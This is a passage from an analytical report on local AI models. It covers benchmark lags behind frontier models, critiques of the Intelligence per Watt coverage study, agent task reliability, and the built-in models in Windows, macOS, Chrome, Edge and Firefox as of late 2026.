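Shams tried to get around this on an iPhone 17 Pro Max by keeping the experts in flash and loading them as each token needed them. The Qwen model he used has 40 layers with 256 experts each and picks 8 per layer, so each token needs 320 experts, which means reading about 0.57 GB from flash if none of them is already in memory. The program needed only about 2 to 3 GB of memory for a 20 GB model, but it was slow. It generated 2 to 3 tokens a second on short prompts and about 2 on longer ones, and one 512-token answer took five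 minutes and required reading 319 GB from storage. Keeping recently used experts in memory helped only partly. On five test prompts, a cache of about 0.6 GB held 39% of the experts the model needed.

Apple also says it chose its design because flash is too slow to swap weights for every token. AFM 3 Core Advanced chooses a set of experts when it reads the prompt, writes many tokens with that set, and chooses again only at intervals. The phone in Shams's long runs read roughly 1 GB a second. At that speed, fetching a gigabyte of experts would take about a second for each choice, while the per-token approach takes about half a second for every token. Apple also reduces the delay by keeping a large share of the experts loaded permanently, so only the rest have to be fetched. It fixes the number of active parameters in advance for each feature, and dictation, for instance, uses 1 billion.

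This approach makes the model somewhat less flexible. A mixture-of-experts model can use one expert for a line of code and another for the comment beside it, but AFM 3 Core Advanced will usually have to use the same experts for both. A long answer may also drift from the subject that determined the choice of experts. Choosing again at intervals should help, though each new choice may require reading from the drive again. Apple's human raters preferred the model's dictation to the previous system's, but Apple's June 2026 announcement gave no benchmark scores showing how close the model's performance with 4 billion active parameters comes to that of the full 20 billion.

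## What small models can do: benchmarks and tests on real queries

Compression can make a model fit in a laptop's memory, but people will only use it if its answers are good enough. Researchers have estimated how many months small models lag behind the best ones, and have counted how many real chat prompts small models answer well. More recently, they have tested small models on tasks that take many steps.

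### Months behind the frontier

The main estimate for home hardware comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025), it found that one top gaming graphics card could run models about as capable as the world's best had been 6 to 12 months earlier. The card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, has 32 GB of its own memory and cost a little under $2,500.

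Epoch first calculated the largest model that the card can hold. It allowed 0.54 bytes per parameter (4-bit weights plus the usual extra data), about 7 GB for the key-value cache of an 8,000-token context and about 2 GB for other software. That leaves room for roughly 40 billion parameters. For the previous card, the 24 GB RTX 4090, it set the limit at 28 billion. Epoch then fitted one straight line to the scores of the best open-weight models under these limits and another to the scores of the best models of any kind, and measured the average gap between the lines in months. For example, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from LG, scored 74% on a set of graduate-level science questions in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%.

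| Benchmark | What it measures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects, with ten options each | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A composite of several benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

The first three lags agree closely, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the index includes the other two benchmarks. Epoch also cautions that developers are more likely to tune small open models for specific benchmarks, which would make the lag in everyday use somewhat longer. The LM Arena figure is consistent with this, because users there ask whatever they like and developers can't prepare for particular questions. But small models were also improving faster than frontier models on LM Arena, gaining 125 points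 a year compared with 80.

One case in Epoch's data may reflect such tuning. Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, which is about the size of a built-in model, scored 61% on GPQA-Diamond in August 2025, level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, a lag of ten months. On MMLU-Pro it scored 52%, close to Claude 2.1 from November 2023, a lag of more than twenty months. A lag estimated from a single benchmark can therefore be badly wrong for a particular small model.

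For open-weight models of any size, the gap is shorter. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), Epoch AI measured it with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, up from three in its October 2025 estimate. The gap would be six months if the open model had to score strictly higher than the older model. The gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

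Epoch thinks the true gap may be larger, since companies don't always release their best models and open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

Newer estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier vary with the skill tested. Barry's comparison of models on computer security in October 2026 put the lag at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly. The most recent and shortest estimates are in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which found that on 3 December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1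 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

Few of these leading models could run on a personal computer. Even a Qwen 3.5 model from Alibaba that ranks below the best open-weight models on Epoch's index has 397 billion parameters and would need about 200 GB at 4 bits. The index also allows a rough update of the one-card estimate. Alibaba's hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model, which would fit on the RTX 5090, scored 145 in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147 by April 2025, so the lag was about ten months. The margin of error on the Qwen score runs from 141 to 151, but the result is consistent with Epoch's estimate of 6 to 12 months.

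### From a graphics card to a laptop

A lag measured on that card is a poor guide to an ordinary laptop, which has much less memory and shares it with the operating system and other programs. If those take half, a 16 GB laptop has 8 GB left. Supporting software takes about 2 GB of that and the cache perhaps 1 GB, which leaves 5 GB for the weights, or about 9 billion parameters at Epoch's rate. On an 8 GB laptop, the same calculation with a smaller cache leaves about 1.5 GB, or just under 3 billion parameters.

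Some models of this size still do well on benchmarks. An 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from its much larger R1 scored 61% on GPQA-Diamond in May 2025, seven months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60%. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Epoch notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer. Benchmarks don't usually count the time this takes. An answer that long would take nearly half an hour at 12 tokens a second, the fastest an ordinary desktop processor can run a model of this size, and about nine minutes on a MacBook Pro with the M5 chip.

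### A million queries

Tests on real requests bear more directly on the Displacement claim, that local models will handle most of what people now ask cloud assistants. In *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues ran more than 20 local models on about a million single-turn queries (one question and one answer, with no follow-up). Most of the team were at Stanford, and two were at Together AI, which sells cloud computing for AI.

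Half of the queries came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT prompts. The other half came from NaturalReasoning, a dataset of reasoning questions, about 70% of them in science, computing and mathematics. The team added 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro and 26,500 from SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate subjects. They removed duplicates, garbled prompts, chat prompts in languages other than English and very long prompts.

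Each answer scored one or zero. On the two multiple-choice sets, a model scored one for picking the right option. On NaturalReasoning, a language model checked each answer against a reference. Chat prompts have no single right answer, so a language model compared the local model's reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba. The local model scored one if its reply won or tied. Coverage is the share of queries on which a model scored one.

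The best local model of 2023, Mixtral 8x7B, covered 23.2% of the queries. Llama 3.1 8B covered 48.7% in 2024, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B covered 71.3% in 2025. This is fast progress, but the three models differ greatly in size. Saad-Falcon and colleagues count a model as local if it uses at most 20 billion parameters for each token. GPT-OSS-120B qualifies because it is a mixture-of-experts model, but all 120 billion parameters still have to be in memory, which takes about 60 GB at 4 bits. The team ran it on a Mac Studio desktop with an M4 Max chip and 128 GB of memory.

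The improvement is smaller between models of the same size. Llama 3.1 8B covered 48.7% of the queries in 2024, and Qwen3-8B covered 57.5% in 2025, a gain of about nine points.

| Model | Weights at 4 bits | WildChat | NaturalReasoning | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (cloud) | n/a | 89.5 | 77.9 | 87.4 | 66.5 | 80.3 |
| GPT-5 (cloud) | n/a | 81.9 | 82.9 | 86.5 | 64.4 | 78.9 |
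| GPT-OSS-120B | 60 GB | 89.2 | 65.0 | 78.3 | 55.3 | 72.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10 GB | 77.3 | 67.3 | 73.4 | 48.9 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 GB | 48.9 | 60.0 | 75.6 | 56.2 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 GB | 50.2 | 57.9 | 73.3 | 51.8 | 58.3 |

The file sizes come from the formula in the previous section. Some scores differ by up to about six points from those elsewhere in the paper. The last column is a plain average of the four tests, so the 12,000 exam questions in MMLU-Pro count for as much as the half-million chat prompts.

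The closest match to a built-in model in this study is Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters and averaged 49.6% on powerful hardware. When the team ran a 4-bit version on an iPhone 16 Pro with 8 GB of memory, it scored 38.0% and took 37 seconds per query. On the Mac Studio, at the same precision, it scored 44.5% and took 3.5 seconds. Two other small models, Google's Gemma 3 4B and IBM's Granite 4.0 H Tiny, scored 32.0% and 28.5% on the phone. The phone can read 60 GB a second from memory, compared with 546 GB for the Mac Studio. An ordinary PC is much closer to the phone, so the phone's results may be the better guide to a cheap laptop.

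### Where the 88.7% comes from

The study's main finding is that local models can handle 88.7% of queries, well above the score of any single model in the table. The team counted a query as handled if at least one of more than 20 local models answered it well.

A score that counts a question as solved if any model in a group gets it right rises with the number of models, even if they are bad. If 20 models guessed at random on MMLU-Pro, where each question has ten options, the chance that all of them would miss a given question is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so together they would solve about 88% of the questions. The real models do far better than guessing and tend to make the same mistakes, so this calculation doesn't explain their result. Still, a high best-of-20 score is weak evidence about what any one user would get. Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge the effect when they explain why their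 local models together beat a group of three frontier models on the reasoning benchmarks.

To get 88.7% in practice, a user would need all the models on disk and a way to know which one was right. A single model on a very large desktop machine gets 71%, and a model the size of the built-in ones gets about 50% or less.

The best-of-local figures are also hard to reconcile. The team reports that the best local model for each query covers 88.3% of NaturalReasoning, but in an appendix it puts the share of those questions that at least one local model can solve at 63.0%. That is lower than the 67.3% that GPT-OSS-20B scores alone, so the two tables must use different questions or models. The team's simulation of mixed local and cloud systems uses 80.7%, the average of the appendix figure and the 98.4% for chat.

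### How much the chat score can bear

Local models look strongest on chat, but chat also has the most lenient scoring. GPT-OSS-120B matched Gemini 2.5 Pro on chat and beat GPT-5 by seven points. On Epoch's index, it scores 141, against 147 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 150 for GPT-5. The nine-point gap to GPT-5 is larger than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Many chat prompts are probably easy enough that several models give good answers, and a tie counts as a success. That rule is reasonable for judging whether a local model is good enough, but it doesn't measure how much better the best model was.

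The judge may also be biased. The team names GPT-4o as the judge in one appendix and Qwen3-235B in another. If it was GPT-4o, it comes from the same company as the GPT-OSS models, which did far better on chat than the Qwen models did. If it was Qwen3-235B, it was comparing each reply with its own. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 also slightly outscored the 14-billion one on chat, though it lost on every other test. Style may account for some of these chat results, because the judge scored open-ended replies on conciseness and creativity as well as correctness.

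Coverage also depends on which model the small models are compared with. Winning or tying against Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from 2025, is easier than matching the cloud assistants of December 2026. Small models have improved since the study too, so a new run might show higher or lower coverage, depending on whether they or the cloud assistants have improved more.

The mix of queries is another reason for caution, because nearly half of the WildChat prompts concern arts, design, entertainment and media, where local models do very well. They are weaker at technical work. At least one local model could handle 99% of the chat prompts about architecture and engineering, but only 41% of the harder NaturalReasoning questions in that field. On the hardest reasoning questions, which made up 16.5% of a smaller sample, local models' success rate rose from 3.3% in 2023 to 4.7% in 2025.

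The study's results are therefore encouraging for the Displacement threshold (more than half of all requests) on computers with a lot of memory, but inconclusive on ordinary ones. Qwen3-8B won or tied on 50.2% of chat prompts, barely above half, and the test used a generous scoring rule and no follow-up questions.

### Energy and routing

The study takes its title from its measure of efficiency, coverage divided by the chip's power draw. The best local combination of model and chip was 5.3 times as efficient in 2025 as in 2023. Better models account for a factor of 3.1 and better chips for 1.7. The 2025 figures imply that the Mac Studio's chip drew about 170 watts while running GPT-OSS-120B, more than a laptop could sustain for long on battery.

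Local chips are still less efficient than those in data centres. Running the same model, Nvidia's B200 server chip achieved 1.4 times the coverage per watt of the M4 Max. Measured per joule, which also accounts for the time each answer takes, the B200 was 1.6 to 2.3 times as efficient, and a specialised chip from SambaNova was 6.5 to 7.4 times as efficient.

Those tests gave each chip one query at a time, which is normal for a laptop but wasteful for a server. When the team gave the B200 64 queries at once, its coverage per joule rose 11 to 20 times. For Qwen3-8B, that makes the B200 roughly 28 times as efficient as an M4 Max serving one user. The measurements exclude cooling and the rest of the data centre, so the real gap may be smaller, but saving energy is still a poor argument for running the same model locally.

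Saad-Falcon and colleagues argue instead that many queries don't need a large model. They simulated a day with 80.2 million queries, in which a router, a program that decides where each request goes, sent each query either to one of four small models on an M4 Max or to Qwen3-235B on a server chip handling 16 queries at a time. Compared with sending everything to the large model, a perfect router would cut energy use by 80.4% and cost by 73.8%. A router that was right 80% of the time would cut them by 64.3% and 59.0%. Some products already use this kind of hybrid routing.

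That last result follows mostly from the team's assumption that every misrouted query goes to the large model. Under that assumption, a router that is right 60% of the time achieves 60% of the ideal saving, and its mistakes waste energy but never produce a bad answer. A real router would sometimes send a hard question to the small model, and the user might not notice that the answer was wrong.

The team also attributes most of the saving to the smaller models rather than the local hardware. A cloud company could run the same small models on its own, more efficient chips and save at least as much. The simulation is good evidence that most queries don't need a large model, but not that the small model should run on the user's computer.

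### Jobs with many steps

People increasingly use AI models as agents, which work towards a goal by taking actions, such as searching, running a command or clicking a button, and reading each result before choosing the next. Single-turn tests measure almost none of this work.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also ran a small test on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 80 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. They compared the same open-weight models on a server and, in more compressed versions, on the Mac Studio, where scores were about two points lower. On Terminal-Bench, for example, GPT-OSS-120B completed 28.2% of tasks on the Mac and 30.4% on the server, and the Mac took about ten times as long. The team concludes that its single-turn findings carry over to these tasks, but the test supports this only for the comparison of hardware, because it included no frontier model.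 The best result on GAIA was 16.4%.

*AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested GPT-5 and 16 open-weight models, with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters, on 30 tasks at six levels of difficulty. All the tasks used the same eight simple tools on a small invented database, so changes or outages on websites couldn't affect the results. The table compares GPT-5 with Google's Gemma 4 26B, the best open-weight model overall. The last column gives the smallest model that scored above 80% even at the lower end of its margin of error.

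| Level | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-5 | Smallest model reliably above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow instructions, no tools | 100% | 80% | 4 billion parameters |
| Use one tool | 100% | 98% | 3 billion |
| Use two tools in sequence | 73% | 82% | None |
| Choose the next step from a result | 53% | 51% | None |
| Combine sources that conflict | 40% | 42% | None |
| Carry out a long plan under constraints | 0% | 10% | None |

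Overall, both models passed about 60% of the time. On the first level, GPT-5 lost points on only one task, because an automatic keyword check didn't recognise the wording of its summary, so its 80% score probably understates its ability. Each level has only five tasks, repeated with different wording, which is too few to establish whether the two models are equal on the middle levels. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so by December 2026 it was well behind the best models.

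The last column shows that a model small enough for an ordinary laptop can follow an instruction or make one tool call, such as looking up a record. No open-weight model of any size was reliable at chaining two calls. The results look somewhat better if a lower success rate is acceptable, since a 2-billion-parameter model was reliably above 70% on two-step chains.

Larger local models have improved quickly at more realistic tasks. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes an open-weight model distilled from the much larger Muse Spark and designed for a computer with 32 GB of dedicated memory. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real faults in software projects, the model solved 76.0% of problems and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B solved 77.2%. On OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a desktop computer, Muse Glimmer scored 65.9% and Qwen3.6-27B scored 75.6%. Qwen3.6-27B also completed 60.7% of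 the tasks in Terminal-Bench, about twice the share that GPT-OSS-120B, which has more than four times as many parameters, completed in a slightly older version.

Meta's comparison includes only models of similar size, though, and its scores are uneven. In a simulated customer-service job at a bank, Muse Glimmer succeeded 23.5% of the time and the other two did worse. Each of the three models would need about 15 GB for its weights, too much for most laptops.

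*Fara-7B* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter Microsoft model built for one kind of job, operating a web browser for the user. At 4 bits its weights would take about 3.5 GB, small enough for a laptop. On WebTailBench, a benchmark of web tasks, it succeeded 38.4% of the time, ahead of an agent built on GPT-4o (30.0%) and OpenAI's own computer-use model (25.7%). GPT-4o was about eighteen months old by then, but beating it with a model this small is still impressive. Even so, few people would trust a program with their shopping if it fails about three times in five.

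### Why small errors add up

Fara-7B took an average of 16.5 actions per task, which helps explain its success rate. If an agent has to get every step right, and each step has the same independent probability of success, its chance of finishing is that probability raised to the power of the number of steps. At 95% per step, the chance of finishing a five-step task is 77%.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 16 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
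|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| 99% | 95% | 85% | 61% | 37% |
| 95% | 77% | 44% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 59% | 19% | 0.5% | Under 0.01% |

A 38.4% success rate over 16.5 steps corresponds to about 94.4% per step. To finish 80% of such tasks, the agent would need about 98.7% per step, or a quarter as many mistakes. A small model that looks nearly as good as a large one on single questions can therefore be far worse at long tasks.

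The calculation is only a rough model. Agents can notice a mistake and undo it. If an agent repaired half of its errors, 95% per step would become 97.5%, and the chance of completing 16 steps would rise from 44% to 67%. Other effects lower the success rate. Gemma 4 26B scored 100% on single tool calls in the AgentFloor test, so multiplication would predict 100% on chains of two, but it scored 73%. Carrying a result from one step to the next seems to be a separate skill, and small models are weak at it.

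The same arithmetic explains why researchers often describe frontier agents by the length of task they can complete. An agent with a 1% error rate per step has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, and halving the error rate doubles that length. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses measurements from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an even chance of completing tasks of about 12 hours. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models of any size reach the same length 4.4 months later, and that task length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. If closed models have kept to that pace, the frontier in December 2026 would be around 40 hours.

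Small models on a laptop are a long way from that, but a developer can work around this by keeping the chain short. At 95% accuracy per step, a program that stops every five steps for the user to check would finish each stretch without a mistake 77% of the time, and a mistake would mean redoing five steps instead of the whole job. Summarising a document or rewriting a paragraph takes only one step, and a person reads the result, which is about the best case for a small model.

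## What Windows, macOS and browsers already include

Microsoft, Apple and Google mostly use their built-in models for short, one-step tasks, such as rewriting a paragraph or transcribing a sentence. The table lists the models as of early December 2026.

| System | Model | Active parameters | Computers | How it reaches the disk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 11 | Phi Silica | 3.8 billion | Copilot+ PCs and some PCs with Nvidia graphics | With Windows on Copilot+ PCs, on request elsewhere |
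| Windows 11, from late January 2027 | Aion Instruct | 2.3 billion | Copilot+ PCs and some PCs with Nvidia or AMD graphics | The same |
| macOS | AFM 3 Core | 3 billion | Macs with Apple's own chips | With Apple Intelligence |
| macOS | AFM 3 Core Advanced | 1 to 4 billion of 20 billion | Macs with Apple's most capable chips | With Apple Intelligence |
| Chrome | Gemini Nano | About 2 or 4 billion | Those that pass Chrome's speed test and have about 20 GB free | Automatic download |
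| Edge | Aion Instruct | 2.3 billion | Many, including some with no separate graphics card | When a site or feature first needs it |
| Firefox | Several, one for each job | Well under 1 billion each | Most | When the user first needs it |

### Windows

Phi Silica can answer prompts, summarise text, rewrite it in another tone or turn it into a table. On a Copilot+ PC it runs on the NPU, and Windows speeds up text generation with speculative decoding. A smaller draft model predicts several tokens ahead, and Phi Silica checks them all in parallel. When the predictions are right, one pass through Phi Silica's weights yields several tokens instead of one.

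On PCs without a fast NPU, the model runs on the graphics processor. Microsoft says the answers are equally good, since the weights are the same. But this version has no speculative decoding and can't compress long prompts. It also drains a laptop's battery faster and may slow down while the user is playing a game or editing video. Users of these PCs can delete the model in the Settings app, under "AI Components".

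Microsoft has given slightly different accounts of how Phi Silica gets onto the disk. It describes the model as included with Windows on Copilot+ PCs, but its Build 2026 announcement said that Windows downloads its models only when a program on the computer requests one. Both could be true if Notepad or another Windows feature requests the model soon after the computer is set up.

Aion Instruct, the replacement, has about 40% fewer parameters. Stored at 4 bits each, its weights would take up under 1.2 GB, down from 1.9 GB. The model could generate text up to 65% faster where memory bandwidth limits its speed. *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model* (Faisal, 2026) describes a 19 November post in which Microsoft says testing will start in December rather than late November, with release to Copilot+ PCs still due in January.

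Programs that share a built-in model have to accept the company's choice of model, and this change will test how well that works. Al-Joundi expects that most developers won't have to do anything. Those who wrote elaborate prompts for Phi Silica, or trained a LoRA for it (a small set of extra weights that adapts a model to one job), will have to revise their work. Aion Instruct also adds an invisible watermark to its text to meet some regions' rules on identifying AI-generated text, and the watermark can break programs that read the output automatically. Even programs that need no changes will produce different summaries in February than they did in December.

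Microsoft also recommends the two models for different uses. Its guidance for Phi Silica includes answering factual questions, but warns against relying on the model as the only source. Faisal reports that the documentation for Aion Instruct describes a model that is not designed to be a source of world knowledge, tends to miss details and struggles with complex reasoning. This fits the evidence that models under about 3 billion parameters hold little rare knowledge and lose more of it in compression. It also limits how far Aion Instruct supports the Displacement claim, since almost half of the messages in the ChatGPT sample were requests for guidance or information.

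For harder jobs, Microsoft announced Aion 1.0 Plan in June 2026. It has 14 billion parameters (about 7 GB at 4 bits) and a context length of 32,000 tokens, and Microsoft intends it to call tools, manage files and direct other agents on "capable devices". The AgentFloor results are a reason for caution, because no open-weight model tested, even at 32 billion parameters, could reliably chain two tool calls. AgentFloor did not test Aion 1.0 Plan, which Microsoft may have trained specifically for such chains.

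Alongside the main model, Copilot+ PCs run separate local models that generate images from a description, pick out the subject of a picture, and remove an object and fill the gap. Microsoft's *Introducing Mu language model* (2025) describes the small model behind an assistant in the Settings app. Microsoft's *Copilot+ PCs are the most performant Windows PCs ever built* (2025) reports that three larger features became generally available on these PCs in April 2025: Recall, which helps people find things they saw or worked on earlier; Click to Do, which offers actions on whatever is on the screen; and an improved Windows search.

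Other companies' programs can use most of these models through the Windows AI APIs, which cover text generation, describing and editing images, reading text in pictures, and search by meaning. But Microsoft restricted the finished version of Phi Silica to developers who obtained a special access token, and recommended experimental releases to everyone else.

The newest of these interfaces turns speech into text. Microsoft launched it as an English-only preview. It also runs on ordinary CPUs, and because few other parts of the system work without special hardware, it may matter more to the average PC owner than anything that needs an NPU.

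Microsoft gives developers a sample program that also works on computers that can't run Phi Silica. It checks for Phi Silica first, then for an open-weight model installed through Foundry Local, and sends the request to Azure if neither is available. A Summarise button built this way keeps a document on the laptop for some people and uploads it for others. The sample doesn't tell the user which happened, although Microsoft's guidance for Phi Silica recommends asking for consent before using a cloud fallback.

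### Models that the developer or user chooses

Foundry Local, which reached general release in April 2026, suits developers who want a particular model or can't assume their customers have new PCs. It works on Windows, macOS and Linux. The catalogue includes OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, several from the Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek and Phi families, and Whisper, which transcribes speech. The software itself is small enough to include in a program's installer.

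Foundry Local accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's cloud service, so a developer can move a feature between a server and the user's computer with few changes to the program. Microsoft also plans to improve the sharing of models between programs, so that fewer programs would store their own copies.

People who aren't developers can use Llama on Windows, a free app from the llama.cpp team and Hugging Face. It runs many companies' models, not only Meta's Llama models. It marks which versions of a model will fit the computer's memory and opens a chat window over any program when the user presses Alt+Space. Quintanilla (2026), in *Run local models in your .NET apps with Llama on Windows*, demonstrates the app with a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma 4 E4B. The app also runs a small server that other programs on the same computer can send requests to. It unloads a model after five idle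 minutes to free memory.

Pandey (2026) reports in *Google's new Mac app keeps your AI chats off the internet* that Google has released a similar Mac app for running its Gemma models offline. All these apps are easier to use than llama.cpp was in 2023. But people still have to know they exist and look for them, so the apps can make local AI common among enthusiasts without making it standard.

### macOS

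Apple announced its third generation of models, developed with Google, in June 2026. Two of them, AFM 3 Core and the larger AFM 3 Core Advanced, run on the device, though Core Advanced works only on Apple's most capable chips. Three more run on Private Cloud Compute servers. Since macOS 15.3 in early 2025, Apple Intelligence, the set of features these models support, has been on by default when people set up a compatible Mac.

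Apple had its own graders compare AFM 3 Core with the 2025 model of the same size on the same prompts. They preferred the new model's answer on 45.6% of prompts and the old model's on 23.3%, with no preference on about 31%. That is a clear improvement for one year at the same size, but Apple chose the prompts and published no results against other companies' models.

The server models improved more. Graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud to its predecessor on 64.7% of prompts and the predecessor on 8.7%, so they chose the new model about nine times in ten when they had a preference. These results suggest that the gap between Apple's local and server models grew during the year, although graders compared each model only with its own predecessor. If the gap did grow, users with both options may have more reason to use the server, even as the local model gets better.

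The larger local model's strongest results are in speech. In Apple's tests, its new synthetic voices averaged 4.15 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.87 for the existing ones. For conversational text, such as a message read aloud, the average rose from 3.82 to 4.24. Apple considers a difference of 0.1 highly noticeable. In dictation, graders preferred the new system in 44.7% of comparisons and the old one in 17.6%. The model does both jobs with only 1 billion active parameters, so neither needs a server.

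However, Apple uses a server model to generate pictures in the Image Playground app, create custom emoji and run the new editing tools in Photos. Microsoft offers local image generation on Copilot+ PCs, so laptops are capable of it, but Apple may have judged that the quality wasn't good enough.

Other developers reach the local model through the Foundation Models framework, a programming interface in Apple's Swift language. According to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Major AI and Developer Tool Updates* (2026), the framework can now also call Apple's server models and outside models such as Claude and Gemini, so an app that uses it may not be running its AI locally. Apple's server models are free for developers with fewer than two million first-time App Store downloads. These developers can choose between Apple's local and server models on quality alone, so the local model no longer has a price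 advantage, which was one of its main attractions. Apple also introduced Core AI, a framework for developers who want to run their own models on Apple's chips.

### Chrome, Edge and Firefox

Chrome's model, Gemini Nano, takes up about 4 GB. According to Google's help page, Chrome downloads the model only if the computer has about 20 GB of free space, an unmetered internet connection and "sufficient device performance". Google has not published what counts as sufficient. Kerns (2026) points out in *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants* that 20 GB is a lot on a laptop with a 128 GB drive. On Kerns's Mac, Chrome without the model took up about 1.5 GB.

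Google uses the model to help spot scam websites, and websites can call it for tasks such as summarising. Chrome downloads it without first asking the user, which caused some anger in spring 2026. If the user deletes the file, Chrome can download it again. Turning off the "On-device AI" switch in the System part of Chrome's settings deletes the models and prevents further downloads.

Microsoft Edge used Phi-4-mini, a model of about 4 billion parameters, until 19 November 2026. It needed at least 5.5 GB of video memory, which ruled out many laptops. Its replacement, Aion Instruct, has no such requirement. Microsoft published the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use.

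Websites can use Edge's built-in model to summarise, write or rewrite text, through interfaces that Microsoft still describes as experimental. A more general interface that accepts any prompt is in an "origin trial", meaning a site must register before its ordinary visitors can use it. Since every site shares one copy of the model, a small website could offer a summary button without paying for a server.

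Edge also has separate models for translation and speech. In June, Microsoft (2026) added interfaces for translating between more than 145 languages on the user's computer and began testing local speech recognition. Speech recognition on websites usually runs on a server, and the site's developer has to set an option to keep the audio on the device. Many probably won't, so users' audio will go to the cloud even when their computers could have processed it.

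Mozilla's Firefox runs a small specialised model on the user's computer for each job, such as translating pages, describing images in PDFs, suggesting names for tab groups and previewing the main points of a linked page. It has no general-purpose model on the scale of Gemini Nano. The chatbot in its sidebar is a cloud assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that the user picks from a list. Since early 2026 a single setting has let people block all of these features and any AI features Mozilla adds later.

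Translation is the clearest success for local AI in browsers. It works on ordinary computers, and users don't have to choose it over a server version. But its models are tiny and can only translate, so it isn't much evidence that general-purpose small models will spread in the same way.

### Where common programs run their AI features

The Default claim is about the programs people already use, so the table covers six common kinds. "Ordinary PC" means a Windows computer that doesn't meet the Copilot+ standard.

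| Kind of program | Program and features | Where the model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Office suite | Word with Microsoft 365 Copilot: drafts, summaries | Server |
| Mail | Outlook with Copilot: summaries, replies | Server |
| Mail | Apple Mail: summaries, rewriting | Both |
| Notes | Notepad: summarise, write, rewrite | Server on an ordinary PC, both on a Copilot+ PC |
| Notes | Apple Notes: summaries, rewriting | Both |
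| Code editor | Visual Studio Code with GitHub Copilot: code, agents | Server, unless the programmer sets up a local model |
| Code editor | Apple's Xcode: line completion, agents | Both (completion local, agents mostly on a server) |
| Photo editor | Windows Photos and Paint: erase, change background | Server on an ordinary PC, both on a Copilot+ PC |
| Photo editor | Apple Photos: new generative edits | Server |
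| Meetings | Windows Studio Effects: background blur, noise removal | Local, on PCs with an NPU |
| Meetings | Teams with Copilot: meeting summaries | Server |

The entries for ordinary PCs come mostly from Thurrott's *Copilot+ PC*, a guide to Windows features. According to the guide, most of the cloud features have usage limits for people without a Microsoft 365 subscription. The entries marked "both" for Apple's programs are imprecise. Apple has said which models handle speech and images, but it says only that its text tools run either on the device or on Private Cloud Compute. A short rewrite probably runs on the Mac, while a long summary may be sent to Private Cloud Compute.

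Microsoft announced in November 2024 that Microsoft 365 Copilot would be able to run models on the NPU (Windows Central, *Copilot+ PCs will finally feel like truly productive AI PCs*). Two years later, a Copilot request in Word still goes to a data centre. Stan (2026), in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*, reports that Microsoft began using its own models in place of OpenAI's and Anthropic's for some features. That changes who supplies the models but doesn't mean they run locally.

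Programmers have the most demanding work in the table, and also the most powerful computers. Microsoft plans to let GitHub Copilot's command-line version divide a job between a server and the programmer's machine. A cloud model would plan the job, judge how difficult each part is and pass the easier parts to a local model. *Advancing the Quality-Efficiency Frontier for Coding AI on Windows PCs* (Vijayan, 2026) describes using low-bit quantisation and speculative decoding to fit coding models onto PCs with Nvidia's RTX Spark chip. Microsoft's own machine of this type has 128 GB of memory, eight times the Copilot+ minimum. The Information's *Microsoft Debuts Nvidia-Powered PCs with On-Device AI* reports that Microsoft promotes the approach as a way to lower customers' costs.

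Some meeting features run on the computer and others on a server, a split that also appears elsewhere in the table. Background blur and noise filtering have to run many times a second throughout the call, so sending that work to a server would be slow and expensive. Summarising the meeting happens once, at the end, and needs a long transcript and a good model. Dictation is more like blur and noise filtering, and image generation is more like summarising. Cost and delay seem to predict where a feature runs better than the sensitivity of the data does, since a meeting transcript is usually far more confidential than a video background.

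### How far the Default claim holds

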